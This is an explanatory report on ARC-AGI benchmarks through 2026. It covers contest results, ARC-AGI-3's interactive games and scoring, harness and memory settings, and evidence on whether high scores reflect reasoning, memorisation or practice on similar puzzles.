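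AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger estimate the cost at $0.000035 a puzzle, over 5,000 times less than NVARC's. They compare the score with those of the top three private entries in 2025, but this comparison favors AlexNot because any developer can study the public puzzles. Even so, this inexpensive symbolic search did much better than the 2020 program had on a test meant to discourage brute force. The way the search is guided probably explains the difference, because 30 seconds is not long enough to try very many combinations.

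Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's model and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. But Nguyen and Trinh averaged 28.96% over repeated runs of NVARC's released model and found that scores from identical set-ups had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a gain of 2.6 points in a single run could easily be luck.

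### The 2026 contest

On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had the best score, 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $150,000 in prize money for reaching 85% and a $275,000 grand prize for the written account of a solution that judges rated highest on six criteria. According to Faisal, the four teams shared the $150,000. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the grand prize.

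The winning solutions are open for anyone to run. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but doesn't explain how Chen's system used either. Nguyen and Trinh's entry scored much lower, reaching 56.67% on the semi-private puzzles, but it gives a better idea of the problems entrants faced because they documented 189 runs.

The researchers' main difficulty was fitting a reasoning model into the time allowed. On the contest's hardware, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B can write about 62,000 tokens for each test grid. That is enough for only one long attempt, although the rules allow two answers. The researchers therefore gave every grid a long first attempt before starting any second ones, and cut off the reasoning at a fixed length. They also had the model write a short Python program after each answer. If the program reproduced all the examples, its output was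 a good candidate for the second answer.

These changes and some extra training on 1,036 of the model's own successful solutions raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from the procedure rather than the training. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the same model with no time limit, so the researchers had recovered roughly what the model could already do.

Nguyen and Trinh did better still with a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has 125 billion weights, divided into many small sub-networks called experts, but uses only 6 billion weights for any one token. That makes it fast, but all the weights still have to fit in memory. Nguyen and Trinh recorded which experts were active while the model worked on ARC training puzzles and used this to help decide which to delete, keeping 296 of the 512 in each layer. The freed memory let the model work on more puzzles at once, and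 with a tool for checking its programs, it reached their best score.

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that existing methods needed only engineering to reach 85% accuracy, but that efficiency still required "fundamental science and new ideas". The claim about accuracy held up well. The claim about efficiency is harder to defend, because the 2026 entries ran on the same hardware, with the same time limit, as NVARC's 20-cent solver. Unless the four teams found such new ideas within the year, engineering was enough to make a high score cheap as well. A defender can reply that efficiency was never only about running costs, and that pretraining an open model is enormously expensive, though its users don't see that expense.

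### What the scores cost in data and money

The table shows what several systems learned from and how they scored. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences in score are not meaningful.

| System | Weights | Learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76 thousand | The puzzle itself | 20–34% | 4% | 20 minutes on a gaming card (first version) |
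| Vakde's transformer | tens of millions or fewer | About 1,000 ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% | 67 cents for a whole run (first version) |
| TRM | 7 million | ARC data | 45% | 8% | not given |
| AlexNot | none | Hand-written patterns | not given | 13% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | 4 billion | General text and 3.26 million puzzle samples | not given | 24% | $0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | General text and further training | 87.5% | 42.4% | $0.45 |
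| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | not public | General text and further training | not given | 54% | $31 |

Systems that learned from more data generally scored higher, but their cost per puzzle did not rise correspondingly. Nine months after Poetiq's system, Qwen3.8-27B scored within 12 points of it for about a seventieth of the price.

Vakde argues that ARC remains unsolved as a test of learning from little data, if we exclude language models and solvers that rely on masses of synthetic puzzles. Chollet's formula broadly supports this, but it counts only knowledge relevant to the task. Most of a language model's training data has no bearing on coloured grids, whereas everything TRM learned came from ARC, so the gap in relevant knowledge is smaller than the gap in data. TRM may well be the more efficient learner on the few puzzles that it and GPT-6.2 both solve, but it has no score to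 compare on the rest.

The small networks are improving too. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5, the best verified commercial model on those puzzles at the start of December 2025, had scored 37.6%.

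## What happened when the test became interactive?

In the first two versions of ARC, the solver sees all the examples at once and only has to find the rule. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions, so the player also has to gather the information. The best models scored under 1% at launch. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its thinking the testers let it keep between moves.

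### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo, and in some games can also click on a cell. Players know which controls are available, but not what each one does or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. In cd82, for example, the player must turn a bucket the right way round and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

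The public games have six to ten levels each. The first level works as a tutorial and is easy enough that random key-presses sometimes clear it, as they do once in 355 tries in the game ls20. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones, and the designers wanted random play to clear these levels less than once in 10,000 tries.

The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Their names are meaningless codes. To keep the games distinct, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical version of the program-length comparisons in Chollet's 2019 formula.

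Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and the remaining 55 are for the offline contest. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them, so practicing on the public set should be of limited use.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, the games call for four abilities. The player has to explore, which in cd82 means trying the keys to see what happens. It has to build a model of the game that predicts what each key will do. It has to set itself a goal, by guessing that it should copy the pattern in the corner. And it has to plan a series of moves and change the plan when something unexpected happens. The grid puzzles mostly tested whether the solver could build a model, since the examples showed what a correct answer looked like.

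### Why count moves?

Chollet had wanted to measure how much feedback a solver needed. The grid puzzles did not measure this, but ARC-AGI-3 comes closer. The player learns something about the game from each move, so the number of moves before a win sets an upper limit on how much experience the player had. A program that tries everything may win eventually, but it will use too many moves to score well.

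The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour or run a program between two moves without penalty. Chollet's formula likewise leaves out computation.

The score still only loosely matches Chollet's definition. Once players understand a game, they must make moves to carry out their plan, and they learn nothing from those moves. The paper estimates how many moves learning takes by comparing the best first attempts with the fewest moves needed by someone who already knew the game, but the official score uses the total. Dividing by the number of moves people make corrects for the length of a level, but not for what a player knew beforehand. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, the test relies on its games being unfamiliar.

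### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. Suppose a typical first-time player finishes a level in *h* moves and the machine takes *a*. The level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

A machine that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50% was too generous for such a performance. The cap of 115% gives some credit for beating people but stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's own formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's announcement both give 115%.)

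Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game score is the weighted average. Here is an invented result for a six-level game:

| Level | Person's moves | Machine's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
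| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | 0% | 6 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 7.71. Dividing that by the total weight of 21 gives a game score of 36.7%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 15 out of 21, or 71.4%, however well the machine played them. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

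To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times as many moves on a level as the median person. A finished level is therefore worth at least 4%, and a model that needs more moves than that limit fails the level.

The weights help to explain the tiny scores at launch. The best model in March scored 0.5%. In a six-level game, the first level, which serves as a tutorial, contributes less than 5% of the score. A model that completed only that level in every such game, using twice as many moves as a person, would score 1.2%.

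### Did the human baseline change?

The scoring did change, but in April, well before GPT-6 Astra was tested. At launch, *h* was the number of moves made by the second-best person on each level, and The Decoder reported at the time that beating that person earned no bonus. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that *h* would come from the median player and that the cap on a level would rise from 100% to 115%.

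ARC Prize gave luck as one reason. In at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made the best possible result impossible. Judging everyone against the second-best player made such luck decisive. The other reason was that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level and still score below 100% because of one poor level.

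The April version of the paper already uses the median, as does ARC Prize's September post on GPT-6 Astra. Switching to the median added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and machines, so it accounts for almost none of the later rise.

ARC Prize takes the median only among people who finished the level, excluding those who gave up. When the number of finishers is even, it uses the slower of the two middle finishers.

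### How people did

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They played about nine games each in 90 minutes and received $115–140 plus $5 for every game they finished. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize gives the number of participants as 458. Each person could attempt each game only once. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

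The designers kept a game only if at least two of about ten people had finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people can solve 100% of the test is therefore true only of the group. According to ARC Prize, individual players finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 out of 14 finished bp35.

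A typical participant would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI used ARC Prize's records to estimate the average on the public games at 48%.

In *momom2's shortform*, a forum writer complained that the foundation had chosen its measure to guarantee high human scores and penalize anything below them, and that the result was close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matched the best human. The first complaint is largely right, since people who fail a level don't affect its baseline. The second is too strong, because the baseline comes from a middling finisher and the scale could distinguish between later models, which scored 8%, 30% and 63%. But the scale compresses differences among weak players and barely measures how far strong ones exceed people.

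### What 160 replays showed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok-4.20 0.1%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why these two models scored so low, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of them playing the public games. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person checked the findings.

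Most often, a model worked out what a key did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these discoveries, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as a version of Breakout, and in other games the models saw Tetris, Pong or Frogger. Their knowledge of these games hurt them, because they wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

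A model could clear a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The first level could be cleared despite this mistake, but the second required the model to match shapes and push them. The model kept the same theory and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 generated more theories, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 recognised that movements were mirrored, then considered Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi as alternatives.

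ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models. But GPT-5.5's repeated reopening of settled questions could also come from losing its earlier reasoning as it played. Three months later, OpenAI found that its next model had been playing with this problem.

### What the model could remember

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the interactive test. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this a "scandalously high grade" compared with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, even though people could beat the games fairly easily. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that the score was so low. The same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

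OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) finds part of the answer in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. According to OpenAI, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief comments it had made with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

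The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, at roughly one character each, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes about 50 moves, so a model could lose the record of a level's start before reaching the end.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

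Five days before OpenAI published the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with this record, but this doesn't show which model was better, because the two scores come from different games. OpenAI used the public set, while Opus 5's score is for the semi-private one. Even with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public set than on the semi-private set.

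### Chollet's rule

ARC Prize kept its harness plain because a harness can contain a good deal of its makers' intelligence, and it did not want to credit the model with that. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on other games. On one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it.

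The first of those results also weakens critics' argument that the text format had held language models back on the grid puzzles. The model reached 97.1% while reading the screen as text, so at least in that game the format was not what had held it back.

Chollet replied to OpenAI that a harness is not allowed if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. General settings are fair, he said, if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He accepted that different companies' models might then run under different conditions, as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

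This rule is sensible because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the people in the study could also remember what they had just thought. But the rule makes companies harder to compare, since some of the difference between two scores may come from how well each company manages its model's memory.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize now reports both conditions. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize can read the notes but not the preserved reasoning.

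| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. Many reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. Compared like for like, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months.

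TNW's headline goes too far, since the adapter contains no strategy for the games and the model still has to work out every rule. But the adapter clearly matters more than how long the model thinks. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
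| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, even the lowest reasoning-effort setting beat the best score with the Standard harness by 34 points. With the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning effort than with a little, possibly because a model that does no private reasoning writes its reasoning in its reply, which the harness keeps, whereas private reasoning is lost. With the adapter, the whole run also cost less at higher effort, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves.

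ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a reasonable demand of AGI, since deciding what to write down is part of working on a long task. But the adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the participants could rely on their memories even though they had no notepads.

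Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. In November ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Other sources put Fable 5.2's Standard score at either 79% or 81.2%, both higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. The discrepancy can't be resolved from ARC Prize's table, which gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model.

Models that did well on the grid puzzles could still do badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%.

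### Making a model write down the rules

Some developers got very high scores from older models by changing how the models approached the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that makes a model work like a physicist. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

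Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are for the easier public games. The procedure was also generous, because if a model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or a higher setting and kept the better result. Under Chollet's rule, a harness designed around these games would not qualify for the official leaderboard.

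The result is still informative, because the models' weights had not changed. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games without such help. Schema addresses the main failure in ARC Prize's replays because it requires the model to write a working program, so the model can't stop at noticing that a key turns the bucket. The models could evidently work out many of the games' rules, but did not do so reliably until they had to check their ideas.

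Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar score with a general kit for building AI agents. The kit's makers say their customers use the same minimal harness for other work, which would put it closer to the kind of help Chollet allows.

ARC Prize had expected good ideas like these to move from harnesses into the models. Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. GPT-6 Astra's play suggests that harness ideas were built into the model in a similar way.

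### How GPT-6 Astra played

GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols. In a game of adjustable mechanisms, one of its notes read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, which lists three changes to make in order. Here 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the mechanisms. Other notes recorded which screen coordinates worked as buttons, or where the player was, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but found these unusually precise and dense.

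ARC Prize also tested the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run code. In a maze with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. These results reflect the model and its tools together, and the people in the study had no such tools.

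With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize noticed that frontier models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people, with little in between.

The comparison probably favors the model somewhat. ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, not for saving moves, and gave them 90 minutes to earn as many bonuses as they could. Under those conditions, pressing a key to see what happens is quicker than thinking it through. The models did not know how they would be scored either, but they could think at length before every move, and the scoring rules do not count thinking. Even so, halving the number of moves means that GPT-6 Astra needed very little experience of each game, which is what the test was designed to measure.

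GPT-6 Astra with the adapter had beaten ARC-AGI-3 by the paper's own criterion, which was to match people's efficiency on games seen for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level, but not necessarily matching the baseline on each one, although ARC Prize has described it that way. A level finished very efficiently can earn up to 115%, so a player with top marks on the first five levels of the invented game above could take 75 moves on the last one instead of 60 and still get 100%.

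ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI. Its games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Real tasks often lack some of these features. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests might measure open-ended innovation.

### What it cost

The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize's test of Opus 4.8 a few months earlier went over its $10,000 limit, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

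ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If people finished 42% of their games, as they did on the public set, each finished game would cost about $35, including the bonus. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra was roughly ten times as expensive as the people it outplayed. The gap may be smaller on the hidden games, where people probably fail more often.

ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity needed to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. This figure is not comparable with the price of using a model, which has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as power.

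### The offline contest

The 2026 competition had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, also limited to offline entries. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second.

Tufa Labs had also won a month-long trial contest in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. That entry was a small image network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. It did not model how the game worked, and tried promising actions until something worked. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had visited and the moves that connected them.

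The contest's winning score in 2026 is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the Standard harness, but the two scores measure different things. Contestants may design their systems specifically for the games, while the official leaderboard is for general models. The contest also uses a different set of hidden games.

Elaborate additions did not always help contestants. At the contest's first milestone, ARC Prize described a prize-winning entry built around the open model GPT-OSS-120B, using a template that the foundation had supplied. The entry's best run had all of the author's additions switched off. The author had also found that success on the public games was a poor predictor of success on the hidden ones.

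## Do high scores show reasoning or preparation for the test?

A model can get a high ARC score without working out the rules as a person would. It may have seen the answers in training, practised on many similar puzzles, or found a rule that gives the right grid but isn't the one the designer meant. Memorised answers explain little of the recent scores. The evidence for practice and unintended rules is stronger, though nobody knows how much practice has helped. A model can also reason well but score badly because it misreads the grids, which explains many of the early failures.

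### Memorised answers

Any large model's training data may include the published solutions to the public puzzles. A model that only repeated those answers would do much worse on unpublished puzzles.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) cites an analysis by Poetiq, which found that many language models were somewhat less accurate on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 than on the public ones. But the public puzzles in that version are also easier, which accounts for some of the difference.

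ARC-AGI-2 allows a better comparison, because people do about equally well on all its evaluation sets. In November 2025 Poetiq reported about 60% on the public puzzles, and ARC Prize then verified 54% on the semi-private ones for Poetiq's system built on Gemini 3 Pro. The two figures may come from slightly different set-ups. Even with the same set-up, a gap of that size would often occur by chance between two sets of 120 equally hard puzzles.

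ARC Prize also monitors this gap, and under its testing policy, a narrowing gap is a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. A narrowing gap is hard to interpret, because the gap also shrinks as scores approach 100%. When ARC Prize tested o3 in December 2024, the gap was 7 points with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 4 points with 1,024 attempts, even though the model and puzzles were the same.

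Scores on the private puzzles are the best evidence against memorisation, because ARC Prize never sends those puzzles to the companies. The four contest entries that passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 ran offline on those puzzles, so they can't have been repeating published answers.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Hiding the puzzles doesn't stop a developer from training a model on vast numbers of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. Once the model has practised on millions of puzzles, a hidden one will probably resemble something it has already seen, so it has little to work out during the test. In Chollet's terms, the practice lowers the generalisation difficulty.

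Chollet and colleagues believe something like this has happened with commercial models, whether by accident or on purpose. They cite a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which ARC Prize's prompt presented the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colours to 3 and 6, so the model had evidently been trained on ARC material and recognised the format from the grids alone.

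Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting. In their view, reasoning models adapt only in areas their training has covered, so a hidden test that closely resembles published material will overstate how well the models adapt elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues could not say how much this had raised the scores. The colour code alone is weak evidence of heavy practice, since a model could learn it by reading about ARC without solving any puzzles.

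A small experiment tested how much models depend on the familiar format. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced every digit in the public puzzles with a symbol, so that 0 became "!" and 3 became "@". The rules of the puzzles don't depend on which characters stand for the colours. GPT-5.2 took each version twice:

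| Public evaluation puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues infer that training on ARC had fitted the model to the usual digits, though they call the experiment preliminary. A model might also find grids of punctuation marks harder even if it had never seen ARC, because such grids are rare, while tables and computer code are full of digits in rows and columns. The model kept about four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and two thirds on ARC-AGI-2, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

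ARC-AGI-3's designers do not report scores on its public games, which differ from the hidden ones, as official results. To show why, they released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize can exclude software built around the games, but it is much harder to exclude training on similar games, because that training happens inside AI companies. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on the semi-private games is therefore good evidence that it wasn't replaying known solutions, but it doesn't show how much the model had been trained on similar games.

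### Newly made puzzles

Puzzles written after a model was trained are a stricter test, and researchers released two sets of them in autumn 2026. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) presents P-ARC, a set of 50 handmade puzzles. Models had one attempt at each grid, mostly at low reasoning effort.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 public training puzzles | P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% |
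| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% |

The drops are large, but the new puzzles are also harder. The team judged them to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, whereas the puzzles in the middle column are among the easiest in ARC-AGI-1. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, and did not test the puzzles on members of the public. We therefore can't tell how much of each drop comes from lost familiarity and how much from difficulty. The number of tokens each model used probably mattered too, since Claude, whose score dropped least, used about twice as many on the new puzzles as GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

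The other set extends ConceptARC, a collection of simple puzzles from Melanie Mitchell's group. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) groups its puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", to show whether a solver grasps a concept in varied settings. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates more puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight open reasoning models averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones.

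The models may have seen the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023. But they ranked in a similar order on the original and new puzzles, as we would expect if the new ones were harder for everyone. Some of the new puzzles also require a different kind of answer. In the original counting puzzles, the solver usually shows the count as a separate bar. On those, o3 scored 80%, against 61% for people. The new counting puzzles require coloured stripes drawn over the input grid, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 33% on them.

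Each new puzzle has ten test grids, so the results show whether a model applies a rule reliably. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Someone who knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right in only about 60% of the puzzles. The model was far below that, although the study has no human results for comparison.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small image network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples of each puzzle, it got all ten grids right in 2% of cases. With 24 examples, it did so in 58% of cases, more than any of the reasoning models. The network's design was the same, so the improvement came entirely from training on more examples of each rule.

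Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the tested models did at release, and they might also do much better on the puzzles in these studies.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also reach the right grid by a rule the designer did not intend. A 2025 study by Beger and colleagues focused on this. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 test grids of ConceptARC and asked for both an answer and a rule in words. Team members then judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with all the examples, or wrong. They did the same for rules that people had written in an earlier study.

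The models in this table read the grids as text, used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code:

| Solver | Grids correct | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

In one puzzle the solver has to give the colour in the middle of a row, and one participant wrote that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it treated the colour codes as quantities when they are only labels. In general, people's rules were more often about objects and shapes, while the models' rules were more often about cells, rows and values.

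How a solver gets the right answer matters because unintended rules generalise less well, even within the same puzzle. The study's figures imply that o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted every example. If we count only correct grids with the intended rule, o3 goes from slightly ahead of people to clearly behind them. Its score falls from 76% to 55%, while the human score falls from 73% to about two thirds, assuming that the 19% of human rules too unclear to classify were like the rest.

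These findings call for caution because a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, though its output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked. The human participants also saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to put in order. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts.

There is also evidence that models learn more than surface tricks. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared pairs of puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, with pairs that didn't. In the layer where the effect was strongest, activity was more alike for the pair with the shared operation 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked similar. The model evidently represents operations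 in a way that carries over between puzzles, but the researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to answer.

*PotARCin* tests whether a model can do anything else with a rule it has found. Given the examples of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the model has to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones;
- make up a new example;
- repair a damaged example;
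- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all five tests on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 38%, all far below their ordinary scores. Some of the drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The team didn't give the five tests to people, so we don't know how large the drop would be for someone who understood the rules.

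The team also reports that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. When the program was right but another answer was wrong, the two agreed in only 21% of cases on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That figure is low almost by definition, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. Error rates after a correct program are more informative. In those cases, GPT-5.4 misjudged only 90 of 3,185 pairs of grids, but it failed to produce a valid new example in 113 of 639 attempts. It could usually apply a rule it had found, but was less reliable at creating new examples of it.

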